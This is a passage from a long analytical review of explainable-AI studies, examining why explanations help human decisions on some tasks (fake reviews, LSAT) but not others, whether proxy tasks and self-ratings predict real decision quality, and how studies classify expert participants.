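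One LSAT experiment found a gain of 24 points and another found roughly none, a difference about as large as the one between the LSAT and RAVEN. If the task were the main cause, the two LSAT results should be similar. They are similar for the expert explanations, because a gain of 7 points with 20 people per group is compatible with no effect, but the result for ChatGPT-5's explanations stands out.

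It is unclear what made the ChatGPT-5 explanations better. They covered every option, but Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the model's top two answers, which didn't help either. A more promising difference is that the 2021 explanations argued for each answer they covered, right or wrong, whereas the ChatGPT-5 prompt asked how each option related to the argument. Readers can probably compare four assessments more easily than two one-sided arguments, but neither experiment tested this.

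### How much room a task leaves for an explanation

The same explanation could also have different effects because one task leaves more room for improvement than another. Guo and colleagues provide a way to measure this. It uses the ideally rational decision-maker from their proof, whose expected payoff is R. When a right answer pays 1 and a wrong answer 0, R is simply the accuracy of the best possible decisions given some information. They define three values:

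- theoretical value = R(features) − R(nothing)
- complementary value = R(features) − R(people's decisions)
- behavioural value = people's accuracy with the explanation − their accuracy without it

R(nothing) is what the ideal decision-maker achieves knowing only the base rates, for example by rejecting every loan if most applicants default. The theoretical value is therefore the most anyone could gain from looking at individual cases.

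R(people's decisions) is the accuracy of an ideal decision-maker who sees only what people decided without the explanation. For a yes-or-no task with balanced classes and errors, this normally equals people's own accuracy. If people were right only 40% of the time, though, the ideal decision-maker would reverse their decisions and be right 60% of the time. The complementary value is what the features could still add to people's judgements, and the information that would add it is called complementary information. The behavioural value is the added effect of the explanation, which an experiment measures directly.

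As an invented example, suppose half of all cases are positive and the best possible use of the features gives 92% accuracy. The theoretical value is then 92 − 50 = 42 percentage points. The complementary value is 32 points if people without the explanation are right 60% of the time, but only 2 points if they are right 90% of the time.

Suppose that an explanation gives people a quarter of the possible improvement in both cases. Accuracy rises by 8 points among people who started at 60% and by half a point among those who started at 90%. With 100 people per group and a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% interval around each estimate is about 3 points either way. An experiment would detect a clear benefit in the first case but not in the second, even though the explanation achieved the same share of the possible improvement. Even an explanation that closed the whole 2-point gap in the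 second case would probably appear to have no effect.

This gives the second premise a definite meaning, because the complementary value is a property of the task and the people doing it together. Tasks differ in how much participants know about them beforehand, and Wang and Yin varied this between the two tasks in their 2021 experiment. Researchers can estimate the complementary value from labelled cases and a pilot study without explanations, which is much cheaper than a full experiment.

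The room for improvement limits how much an explanation can help but not how much it can hurt. When the features are text or images, every case is unique, so a naive estimate would give the ideal decision-maker perfect accuracy. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and checking the result on cases they had set aside, so their estimate of the ideal accuracy depends partly on how they form the groups.

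Even when a task leaves people plenty of room to improve, the available explanations may add little of the information they need. Guo and colleagues also calculate how much an ideal decision-maker who already knows people's decisions would gain from seeing only the explanation. They estimated this for chest X-rays, inferring doctors' decisions from radiology reports. The ideal decision-maker would gain substantially from the patient data, but very little directly from LIME, SHAP or either of two kinds of similar example. Any large benefit would have to come from explanations helping doctors to use the rest of the data better.

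### Fake hotel reviews and sentiment

Guo and colleagues applied these measures to two published studies with very different results. One is the fake hotel review experiment mentioned earlier, from Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018). According to a table that Bansal and colleagues compiled, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, which is close to chance, people with AI assistance 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%.

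In the other task, from Bansal and colleagues' study, people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. This is easy for most readers. People alone got more than 80% right, and the researchers chose the reviews so that the AI got 84%.

On the fake reviews, similar examples added 8 points, close to the 10 from highlighted words and the 7 from random highlights. On the beer and book reviews, where people judged sentiment, the four types of explanation had effects between −2 and +1 points. The measured room for improvement fits this difference. On the fake reviews, people's decisions without explanations captured only about a fifth of the attainable gain. On the sentiment tasks, almost none of the explanations contained information that people's judgements lacked. The exception was highlighting the words that supported the AI's answer in book reviews, which added only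 about 1 point.

Guo and colleagues say that their framework would have predicted the failure on sentiment if applied before the study. That is plausible, but they already knew the results of both studies, and two studies provide only one contrast. A stronger test would be to estimate the complementary value for a dozen tasks before running the experiments.

The benefit of random highlights is also hard to explain if explanations work by supplying missing information. Highlighting random words adds no information about whether a review is fake beyond what the review already contains, yet it produced most of the benefit. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully. That would fit the framework, which allows for explanations that help people use the features better.

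There is a less flattering possibility. The AI was right 87% of the time on the fake reviews, far more often than people were. Suppose that highlights of any kind lead people to follow 10 points more of its advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. Accuracy then changes by

0.87 × 10 − 0.13 × 10 = +7.4 points.

This does not require people to understand anything. On the beer reviews, people who saw only the prediction and its confidence were already right 89% of the time. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, so they must have been following at least 87% of its correct advice. That left much less to gain from extra compliance, and following more of the wrong advice would offset the gain.

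Bansal and colleagues saw signs of such compliance in their own data. They also noticed that in all the earlier studies they list as reporting benefits from explanations, the AI alone did better than the people it was helping, with or without explanations. For example, when people classified incomes, they got 65% right alone, the AI got 75%, and the two together got 73%. For nutrition, the figures were 46%, 75% and 74%. When the AI is more accurate than the people using it, almost anything that makes them defer to it will improve their accuracy.

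Much of the apparent difference between tasks could therefore come from how far the AI outperforms the participants. Researchers largely determine this gap when they choose the model, cases and participants. On the same task, a better model would widen the gap and more skilled participants would narrow it. A bank whose model is only slightly more accurate than its credit officers should not expect the benefit that Lai and Tan found, even if the explanations make the officers just as likely to follow its advice.

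The gap between people and the AI depends on whether they make the same mistakes, as well as on how accurate each is. Bansal and colleagues ran experiments on beer and book reviews with the same kind of model and explanation, the same recruitment method and the same AI accuracy. When the AI was wrong, highlighting the words behind its answer increased participants' accuracy by 5% on the book reviews but reduced it on the beer reviews. Most people could see the AI's mistakes on the book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that these participants learned to be wary of the AI, and one reported giving up on its advice after two wrong answers. If this is right, an explanation can help on one version of a task and hurt on another, even when most reviewers would call them the same task.

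### Complexity, format and ease of checking

Other researchers have looked for the relevant difference in the structure of the task. Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, propose comparing tasks by their complexity, using three measures from Robert Wood's earlier work:

- Component complexity is the number of distinct pieces of information. A defendant's profile with seven attributes, plus a model's prediction, scores 8.
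- Coordinative complexity is the number of steps. Making an initial decision, reading the prediction and making a final decision scores 3.
- Dynamic complexity is how much the information or the steps change along the way.

They scored the tasks in 127 papers from 2019 to 2022 and found that very few researchers had considered complexity when designing their studies. The scores would be useful if tasks with similar complexity produced similar effects, and they argue that findings from low-complexity tasks generalise to one another. But the two tasks that Guo and colleagues compared are a counterexample. Fake-review detection and sentiment analysis both have a component complexity of 4 or 6, depending on the study. Bansal and colleagues' sentiment task has more steps than the fake-review tasks (50 against 20), but only because the scoring counts each review as a step.

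The scores also depend heavily on the interface. Explanations count as additional information, so they make a task more complex by definition, and studies of the same subject can get very different scores. Component scores for predicting reoffending range from 8 to 132, though the study that scored 132 also included loan risk and displayed many variables as scatter plots. Salimzadeh and colleagues present their scheme as a first step and note that it leaves out the stakes of a decision and how hard different displays are to read.

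Whether an explanation helps seems to depend more on how hard people find the task than on how many parts it has. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats reliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against the benefits. On this account, people will use an explanation to check the advice if it saves them enough effort. In the experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance, compared with predictions alone, when the task was harder. People used explanations less and over-relied more when the explanations were harder to understand. Larger bonuses for correct work also reduced over-reliance.

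This is better evidence for the second premise than a comparison of separate studies, because the researchers deliberately varied the difficulty. But difficulty alone can't be enough for explanations to help. They didn't help on the RAVEN puzzles, which were so hard that unaided accuracy was 24.6%, when guessing would give 12.5%. On the cost-benefit view, those explanations must not have made checking any easier.

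One possible reason is the format of the explanation. Research on when people do better with tables and when with graphs led to the idea of cognitive fit, which is that information helps most if its form suits the way people have to solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues similarly suggest that because a RAVEN puzzle is spatial, people have to translate a written explanation back into shapes and positions, whereas an LSAT question and its explanation are both text.

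The heatmaps didn't help on RAVEN even though the puzzles are also visual, so matching the medium is not enough. A heatmap shows which parts of the image affected the network's output, but a person solving the puzzle needs to know the rule that connects the panels. A visual explanation that drew the rule step by step would be a fairer test of cognitive fit.

Researchers also choose explanations to suit the task, which makes it hard to find the same explanation on different tasks. Bansal and colleagues highlighted words in the beer and book reviews, but they switched to written arguments for the LSAT because highlighting can't easily convey something like a contradiction. This was a sensible way to help participants, but it means that a comparison between their tasks is partly a comparison between types of explanation.

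*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers the simpler principle that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. If an AI says that 8,051 is not a prime number and explains that 83 × 97 = 8,051, anyone can check this in a minute, and it doesn't matter how the AI found the factors or whether it is usually reliable. A feature attribution for Cora's loan application doesn't allow such a check, because no list of scores can establish whether she would have repaid. Fok and Weld argue that for most tasks, no explanation method makes the answer easy to verify, and that this is why explanations so rarely help people and AI do better together than either does alone.

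The fake-review results are consistent with this for joint performance, since people with AI assistance stayed well below the AI's own accuracy. They are harder to square with the stronger claim that explanations are useful only for verification, because highlighted words raised accuracy by 10 points even though they can't prove that a review is fake.

If an explanation states the rule behind a RAVEN puzzle, people can in principle check that rule against the panels. Yet those who read the language model's explanations corrected only 16.2% of its errors, the lowest rate of any group with AI, although the differences between groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). Evidently, people don't always check answers even when they could. In Bansal and colleagues' LSAT experiment, only 2% of participants reported using the explanations to validate the AI's reasoning, perhaps because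 checking took too much work.

Guo and colleagues object to the principle itself, arguing that verifiability corresponds to usefulness only when the explanation directly reveals the true answer. An explanation can also help by changing how people use other information. Suppose a credit officer sees that the model rejected Cora largely because of her existing loan, but knows that she paid it off last week. The attribution doesn't verify or refute the prediction, but it gives the officer a reason to rely on the prediction less. Similarly, a note that the model is often wrong about self-employed applicants could improve decisions, even though it contains no information about any particular applicant's finances.

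This objection seems correct if "verify" means establishing that an answer is right. If it also includes finding reasons to doubt an answer, the officer's use of the attribution is a kind of verification, and the two positions are close. They still lead to different research. Someone who accepts Fok and Weld's principle would look for tasks with checkable answers, whereas Guo and colleagues' approach is to measure what people are missing on any given task.

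*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) uses a distinction between "emulating" and "discovering" tasks that connects these accounts. In an emulating task, such as judging sentiment, people define the right answer and the AI imitates them. In a discovering task, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, the answer depends on something outside human judgement. Explanations can add little to an emulating task because people mostly know the answer already. They could add more to a discovering task, where people lack information, but people often cannot check what the AI tells them. On this reasoning, explanations should be most valuable for problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. The LSAT may be closer to this than either kind of review, but so is RAVEN, so the right type of task would at best be necessary,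 not sufficient, for explanations to help.

Liu and colleagues also provide some evidence for the first premise from within a single study. They compared cases that resembled the AI's training data with cases that did not, such as young defendants for a model trained on older ones. People agreed with the AI more on cases that resembled the training data when predicting reoffending, but less on such cases when guessing someone's profession from a short biography.

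### Findings that carry over between tasks

Some results do hold across tasks. Liu and colleagues let people change the input, such as a defendant's details, and see how the prediction changed. This did not reliably improve performance on any of their three datasets, two on reoffending and one on professions. Bansal and colleagues' explanations produced no significant gain on beer reviews, book reviews or LSAT questions. Both studies used lay participants, so these results may not apply to professionals.

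In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) looked for general principles about what makes an explanation easy to use. They invented two domains participants could know nothing about, recommending meals and prescribing medicines to aliens. The explanations were lists of if-then rules, and the researchers varied their length, the number of newly defined concepts and how often terms recurred. Participants used the rules to predict the system's recommendation (a common stand-in task), to check a given recommendation, or to say if changing the input would affect whether the recommendation was right. Of the 900 people they recruited, 367 passed the practice questions and stayed in the analysis.

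Each new concept added about 6 seconds to the response time in both domains, and each extra line about 1 second. People were also slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules just spelled it out each time, which was the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Across all outcomes, they found 21 effects that were statistically significant in at least one domain. For 19 of them, the 95% intervals in both domains lay on the same side of zero. The other two were inconclusive in the medical domain, and none clearly reversed. (The text and the table disagree about which domain had the significant effect of length, but the estimates are similar in both.)

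Questions about a changed input took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer than predicting the recommendation. But longer and more complicated explanations had effects in the same direction across question types, so a designer could reasonably assume that unfamiliar concepts will slow readers down on other tasks too.

The results were consistent across the two domains partly because both had the same logical structure, with symptoms and drugs in place of settings and foods. They differed much less than loan decisions differ from chest X-rays. Consistency is also more likely for the time needed to read a set of rules, which depends mostly on the rules, than for the benefit to a decision, which depends on what the reader already knows and how good the AI is. Lage and colleagues found no clear effect of any of these variations on accuracy, which they attribute to having told participants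 to put accuracy before speed. Their results are a good guide to how much effort an explanation requires, but not to whether it will improve decisions.

Cau and Spano's *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (2025) uses a more realistic pair of tasks. It combines data from 146 people in their loan experiment with data from 96 people who screened job applicants. It compares local explanations, which score the features behind one prediction, with what it calls model-centric explanations, such as rules or summaries of the model's general behaviour. When the AI was right, local explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by a factor of 1.46. The paper's coefficients imply that accuracy rose from about 49% to 59% when the AI's confidence was low and from about 73% to 81% when it was high. Both increases are somewhat larger than the "about 6%" given in the text. High confidence had a larger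 effect than the type of explanation, with an odds ratio of 2.83.

Cau and Spano chose two domains to strengthen the external validity of their findings, but a pooled estimate strengthens it only if the effect is similar in both. They don't report whether the effect was similar. The same average could come from equal gains in lending and hiring, or from a large gain in one and none in the other. The model-centric explanations also differed, with individual rules for loans and broader descriptions of the model for job applicants.

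The analysis left out people who saw no explanation, so although local explanations did better than model-centric ones, it is unclear whether either did better than the prediction alone. The accuracy result also covers only cases where the AI was right, so an explanation that made people more willing to accept any advice would have produced the same gain.

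## Stand-in tasks and self-reports in place of real decisions

Experiments with real decisions are slow and expensive, so researchers often replace the decision with a proxy task, such as guessing whether a model approved a loan, or measure self-reports, such as trust ratings, instead of performance. In both cases, they assume that an explanation that does well on the substitute will also help people make the real decision.

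### The nutrition experiments

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption with one decision, whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on a plate of food. The study used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that was wrong on a quarter of them. One type of explanation showed four plates that the AI classed as similar. The other listed the main ingredients the AI had identified, including mistakes such as labelling beets as bacon. Everyone who got explanations saw both types, each for half of the meals.

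In one online study, 183 people saw each meal, its true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In another, 102 people made the decisions themselves. Of these, 18 had no help from the AI, 19 saw only its recommendations, and 65 saw recommendations with explanations. In a third study, held in person, 11 people, mostly graduate students, made the same decisions with explanations while thinking aloud.

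| | Predicting the AI (183 people) | Deciding with its help (65 people) | Deciding while thinking aloud (11 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the examples | 62% | 37% | 8 of 11 |
| Trusted the examples more | 58% | 35% | 9 of 11 |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong: examples | 40% | 63% | not reported |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong: ingredients | 41% | 48% | not reported |

People who predicted the AI's decisions preferred the examples, while people who made decisions online preferred the ingredient lists. The 25-point difference is more than three standard errors. Buçinca and colleagues got the same main results when they repeated both online studies.

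The evidence on accuracy is more mixed, because both studies lead to the same conclusion about overall accuracy. People predicted the AI correctly 64% of the time with either type of explanation, and overall accuracy in the decision study didn't differ significantly either. Weighting the results for right and wrong advice gives about 74% with examples and 73% with ingredient lists. The two types differed only when the AI was wrong. In those cases, examples helped people catch more of its mistakes, which nothing in the prediction study had indicated.

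Buçinca and colleagues think the preferences flipped because of attention. People can't predict the AI without studying the explanation, but they can make a decision while barely looking at it. Thinking aloud would push them to study it, which would explain why the in-person results resemble those of the prediction study. This is plausible, since participants in the prediction study rated the ingredient lists as more mentally demanding. But nobody measured attention, and graduate students may differ from online workers. The in-person participants also seem to have accepted wrong recommendations more often with examples, the opposite of what happened online. Eleven people are too few to settle this, but the results suggest that even a study of actual decisions can mislead if its procedure changes how people use the explanations.

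### Predicting a model and deciding well

The right answer in a prediction task is whatever the model outputs, while the right answer in a real decision depends on what is true, so on a yes-or-no question the two are opposite whenever the model is wrong. Suppose the model rejects Cora's application for a long loan that she would have repaid. Someone who has noticed that the model rejects long loans can predict this without realising it is a mistake. An experienced credit officer might approve her based on her file, without looking at the model, which would be a good lending decision but would be marked wrong in a prediction task.

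People can also predict a model's answers fairly well just by knowing the correct ones. In the nutrition study, participants could see the true fat content, so anyone who ignored the explanations and always gave the true answer would have matched the AI about 75% of the time. Participants averaged only 64%.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed two prediction tasks to stop people from scoring well by giving the true answer instead of predicting the model's output. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an edited version of the input. For the forward task, the model was right on exactly half of the cases, so giving the true answer was no better than guessing. In that task, people also saw explanations only for cases they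 were not tested on, because LIME displays the model's predicted probability, which would have given the answer away.

One study tested five explanation methods on film reviews and income data. Its 32 undergraduate participants made 2,166 predictions, before and after seeing explanations. LIME improved predictions on the income data by 11 points. Prototype explanations, which show a similar known case, improved counterfactual predictions by about 10 points. These were the only significant results among 20 overlapping comparisons, where chance alone would produce about one. The 95% intervals extended roughly 8 to 13 points either way, so the tests could easily have missed moderate benefits.

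*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence that predicting a model's output well does not mean making better decisions with it, because the same people did both tasks. In the first of its four experiments, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. Most had help from a linear model with either two or eight features. Some of these people could see the weight the model gave each feature, while the others saw only its inputs and predictions. For each apartment, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

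People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output. But they followed it no more closely than people followed the eight-feature model with hidden weights, even though doing so would have made them more accurate. Their price estimates were not meaningfully better either. In a second experiment with 750 people, those who saw the two-feature model's weights again predicted its output better but followed it no more closely.

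When the model priced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment far too high, people who saw the model's weights corrected the price less than people who didn't. This harm seems to depend on the procedure. It essentially disappeared when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and people who saw the weights also corrected errors better in an experiment where everyone made their own estimates first. Information overload is a reasonable explanation, since people who are busy reading the weights may overlook an apartment's unusual features.

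People who predict a model's outputs well may still not know how it works. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would label abstract curves. The label depended on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a dip, and a heatmap marked that stretch. When the heatmap was fully accurate, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the labels correctly, but only 12 of those 23 could name the rule. Some of the other 11 may have understood it but struggled to put it into words. The study distinguishes predicting a model from describing it, but it can't show whether people who predict well also make good decisions, because the simulated AI was always right.

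### Ratings and performance

In the nutrition study, people preferred and trusted the ingredient lists but caught more errors with the examples. Other studies have found similar gaps between people's ratings of explanations and their performance with them. On film reviews, Hase and Bansal's students gave LIME the highest average rating of the five methods, 4.8 out of 7, though it changed their accuracy by only 1 percentage point. An increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. That interval is consistent with a modest relationship, but it is too wide for a researcher to rely on ratings when choosing between methods.

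Baer and colleagues' results suggest that ratings are more informative when explanations are accurate. The researchers shifted some heatmaps so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area covered the right stretch of the curve. At the two lowest levels, people predicted 54% and 53% of the labels correctly, barely above chance, yet about four in ten said they understood how the AI worked. Ratings had a weak to moderate correlation with prediction accuracy (0.28 to 0.43) when the heatmaps were fully accurate, and mostly none otherwise. If this holds more widely, ratings are least useful for one of their main purposes, detecting bad explanations.

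The most striking gap comes from a study about assigning academic papers to peer reviewers. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, used a stand-in for this decision, in which 271 online participants matched a news summary to one of three articles. A language model gave each article a similarity score. On the hard questions, where the articles covered the same topic, the article with the highest score was correct only a third of the time. Participants' accuracy on these questions depended heavily on what else they saw:

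- With the scores alone, they got 46.6% right.
- With SHAP highlights, which marked the words that raised or lowered the score, they got 35.2% right.
- With highlights from a program that picks out an article's key sentences, they got 36.7% right.
- With highlights of passages that resembled the summary, they got up to 58.6% right.

Most participants in every group that saw highlights said they were helpful, including the two groups whose performance the highlights had worsened. In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023) say the explanations made people more confident, but the original study reports ratings of helpfulness.

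The SHAP result makes sense because SHAP explained a score that was nearly useless on hard questions. In one example about a volcano, the rise in river levels identified the right article, but the SHAP highlights didn't visibly mark that detail. The groups didn't differ significantly on easy questions, so the damage in real peer review would depend on how many assignments are hard. It would also depend on whether academics who know the reviewers would be misled in the same way, which a study of news articles can't show.

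Ratings are useful for measuring whether people accept a tool. A bank's credit officers might refuse to use a tool they dislike, and then its effect on their accuracy would be irrelevant. But the bank would still need to measure their decisions to learn whether the tool makes them more accurate.

### What proxy tasks are good for

Proxy tasks are easier to run and allow precise control. Baer and colleagues could set the exact accuracy of their heatmaps only because they had invented the data and the rule. Kim and colleagues could compare four kinds of highlights without recruiting conference organisers, and they present their task as a first test for new methods. Chen and Talwalkar recommend using such tests to narrow down the methods before a study with real users. They had also worked on a study of fraud analysts, who had to take time away from their jobs to participate.

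Researchers can screen explanations even more cheaply by using an algorithm in place of participants. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes training an algorithm to make the same judgement as participants from the information they would see. If the algorithm fails, that information may be insufficient, but people might still fail to use it even if the algorithm succeeds.

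Baer and colleagues argue that helping people predict the AI's output is a "minimal requirement" for explanations, because those that fail at this in a controlled setting are unlikely to improve decisions. Research on fake hotel reviews offers a possible counterexample. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) found that explanations didn't help people predict a model's output on this task, even for simple linear models, although participants could edit the reviews and watch the output change. Yet highlighted words did help people spot fake reviews in Lai and Tan's experiment, though the models and explanations differed and people may simply have followed the AI more. Still, a researcher who first tested whether highlights helped people predict the model might well have discarded them.

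Screening seems safer for catching explanations that people can't make sense of at all, because a format that confuses people in a simple task will probably confuse them in a harder one. When Baer and colleagues asked what pattern the AI used, 23 of the 200 participants described only the heatmap and not the curve underneath.

Sometimes predicting the model is the real goal. An auditor might want to know whether the bank's model would still have rejected Cora if she had been 35 instead of 57. The auditor doesn't need to know whether she would have repaid, so counterfactual simulation is close to the auditor's actual job. Guo and colleagues likewise treat finding threats in a model's behaviour and supporting decisions as separate uses of explanations.

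Researchers now apply the same test to language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) examines whether a model's own explanations help people and AI judges predict its answers, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares such explanations with feature attributions put into words. Even for auditing, the choice of cases matters, because someone who predicts a model well on ordinary inputs may still miss the rare ones on which it behaves harmfully.

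### When a stand-in ranks explanations correctly

A stand-in doesn't have to produce the same numbers as the real decision. To choose between explanations, it only has to rank them in the same order. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, give a condition for this. They wrote it for AI models that stand in for human participants, but the algebra works for stand-in tasks too. Let D₁ and D₂ be the average results of two explanations in the real decision, and let e₁ and e₂ be the amounts by which the stand-in gets each of them wrong. The order is certain to survive if

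|e₁ − e₂| < |D₁ − D₂|.

A stand-in task can rank two explanations correctly even when its results are far off, as long as they are off by a similar amount for both. In the nutrition studies, the errors differed too much. When the AI was wrong, examples led to 63% correct decisions and ingredient lists to 48%, a gap of 15 points. The prediction study gave 40% and 41%, which were 23 and 7 points too low. The 16-point difference between these errors was just enough to cancel the 15-point gap, so the prediction study did not rank examples higher.

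Real differences between explanations are usually small, which makes it hard to rank them correctly using a stand-in for real decisions. In Haag's meta-analysis, the average effects of the explanation types differed by at most 0.13 standard deviations, or about 1 point of accuracy if individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. A stand-in that overstated one type's benefit by 2 points more than another's could easily make the worse type look better.

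Validating a stand-in also requires comparing more than two explanations. A stand-in that ranked explanations at random would pick the better of two half the time and order three correctly one time in six. Kenny and colleagues had 14 AI models take part in adaptations of five earlier human studies, and the average rank correlation with the human results was an encouraging 0.65. However, three of the studies compared only three conditions, and half of all possible orderings of three conditions correlate positively with the human ranking. They also treat the human rankings as exact. In a study that taught people about blood alcohol, the three groups scored 59.0%, 61.4% and 63.6%, so another sample of people might have produced a different order.

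*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) used AI models to simulate people deciding whether to rely on an AI's partial answers, and tested how closely the simulations matched the way people's reliance changed with the subject of the question. The most accurate simulation was off by 8.3 percentage points on these changes, and the paper concludes that the models it tested can't replace measurements of real people.

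The nutrition experiments used a stand-in task, while these 2026 studies use stand-ins for the people. Baer and colleagues describe a closer test by Kares and colleagues, who evaluated three kinds of saliency map using ratings, proxy tasks for understanding, and computed scores. Which map came out best depended on the method, so at least one method would lead to the wrong choice of map for any given decision.

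## What counts as an expert

In the earlier example, an explanation that helped novices by 6 points and cost specialists 2 lowered average accuracy by 1.2 points at a bank where 10% of the staff were novices. But that share depends on a definition. If the bank counted everyone without a formal credit qualification as a novice, the share might be 40%, and the same calculation would give

0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × (−2) = +1.2 points.

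The forecast changes sign although the staff are the same people. (The two group effects might not apply any more either, because the study that estimated them may have sorted people differently.)

Researchers who study AI explanations disagree about which kind of knowledge makes someone an expert, and they often don't check whether their participants have it.

### Four kinds of expertise

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) separates three kinds of expertise. Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject area, such as lending or medicine. AI expertise is knowledge of how models and explanation methods work. Data-analysis expertise is skill in exploring data and using statistics. The scheme leaves out task expertise, which is skill at the specific judgement a study tests, such as deciding whether a chest X-ray shows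 a collapsed lung.

A person can have any one of these without the other three. A lawyer who specialises in consumer credit knows the domain but may never have decided a loan application. A clerk who has sorted thousands of loan files and later learned how each loan turned out could become good at predicting defaults while knowing little about finance, statistics or machine learning. An engineer who deploys language models may never have analysed a table of loans. A hospital statistician could analyse one competently without understanding credit or how to train a neural network.

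These four people would notice different things in the same explanation. In Cora's feature attribution, the loan's duration and her age both counted against her. The engineer knows that the scores describe the model and are not evidence that long loans cause defaults. The lawyer might worry about age discrimination. The clerk may remember that applicants like Cora usually repay, and the statistician would want to know how many 57-year-olds were in the training data. A study that found a benefit for "experts" would be hard to apply without knowing which kind of expert took part.

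### How surveys classify and count experts

Surveys of the field draw the line between experts and non-experts in incompatible places. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Hashemi, Darejeh and Cruz, 2023) groups AI developers and researchers with doctors, pathologists and police officers as "domain expert users", though it subdivides the group into AI experts and "non-AI domain experts". Its non-expert users are people whom AI decisions affect directly, such as patients and loan applicants. A machine-learning researcher would therefore be an expert at work and a non-expert when applying for a mortgage, so the categories partly describe people's relation to the system rather than what they know.

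In *Should We Trust (X)AI?*, Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues (2020) reviewed 35 papers that present new explanation systems, 18 of which designed explanations for people with high machine-learning expertise. They noticed that when the model was a deep neural network, researchers often treated machine-learning experts as domain experts too, regardless of what the data were about. This is defensible if the task is to debug the network, because then the network is the subject matter. But it is misleading to treat a result from engineers inspecting a skin-cancer model as evidence about dermatologists.

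In *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman (2023) coded clinicians, lawyers and similar professionals as domain experts, and people with a background in programming, IT or machine learning as technical experts. Of the 220 studies they reviewed, 14 (6.4%) targeted only domain experts, and another 9 (4.1%) targeted both groups.

Much of the difference between that figure and the one in *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated* (Nguyen, Canossa and Zhu, 2024) is only apparent. The paper reports that domain experts appear in 46.7% of "the surveyed publications", but this is 7 of the 15 papers that studied users' needs or reasoning as part of the design process. Its overview of all 53 surveyed papers includes 22 (41.5%) with domain experts among their participants, 18 of which (34.0% of the total) have only domain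 experts.

| Survey | Papers | Whom it counts as domain experts | Any domain experts | Only domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Carman | 220, from 2012 to 2022 | Clinicians, lawyers and similar professionals | 10.5% | 6.4% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 53, from 2000 to 2022 | Professionals, but also game players | 41.5% | 34.0% |
| Ziadeh and Knoche | 37 | Domain experts whom the system is meant for | About 30% | Not comparable |

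(Ziadeh and Knoche write that 12 of 41 papers tested the intended domain experts. Their account of the method gives 37 studies, and their table seems to list one of the expert studies twice, so the right count may be 11 of 37. Both come to about 30%.)

The like-for-like figures for the first two surveys are 34.0% and 6.4%, still more than a fivefold difference. Differing definitions of an expert explain a little of the gap, since Nguyen and colleagues count experienced players of a strategy game as domain experts, whereas Peters and Carman would probably have coded them as lay users. But reclassifying the two clearest cases only lowers 34.0% to 30.2%.

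How the papers were selected probably matters more. Nguyen and colleagues searched only the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), whose conferences publish much of the research on how people use computers. They also included papers that only interviewed people about their needs. Peters and Carman searched three large databases and required each study to ask people about AI explanations. Their sample is the broadest of these, so the best estimate for the years up to mid-2022 seems to be that about one study in ten involved domain experts.

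### Credentials, years of work and self-ratings

Researchers who agree on the kind of expertise they want must still decide what evidence of it to accept. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) allows an unusually good comparison of the options. In it, 223 doctors in the US and Canada diagnosed chest X-rays with the help of advice. The study classed the 106 radiologists as task experts and the 117 internal and emergency physicians as non-task experts, because these physicians often review chest X-rays but have little formal training in doing so.

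This credential predicted performance. Being a radiologist multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.2 (95% interval 1.4 to 3.5), which in their model is the difference between about 85% and 93% accuracy for otherwise similar doctors. Each additional year of work multiplied the odds by 0.99 (0.97 to 1.01), so ten more years would change them by between −26% and +10%. Ranking the two groups by years of work would have put them in the wrong order, since the internal and emergency physicians averaged 10.8 years and the radiologists 9.5.

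Being a radiologist is still a crude measure of expertise. Doctors in training could take part, and the least experienced radiologist counted as a task expert after only six months of work, while a non-radiologist with 40 years of practice did not. The title also doesn't show which images a radiologist reads, and someone who has spent a decade on knee scans may not be an expert on chest X-rays.

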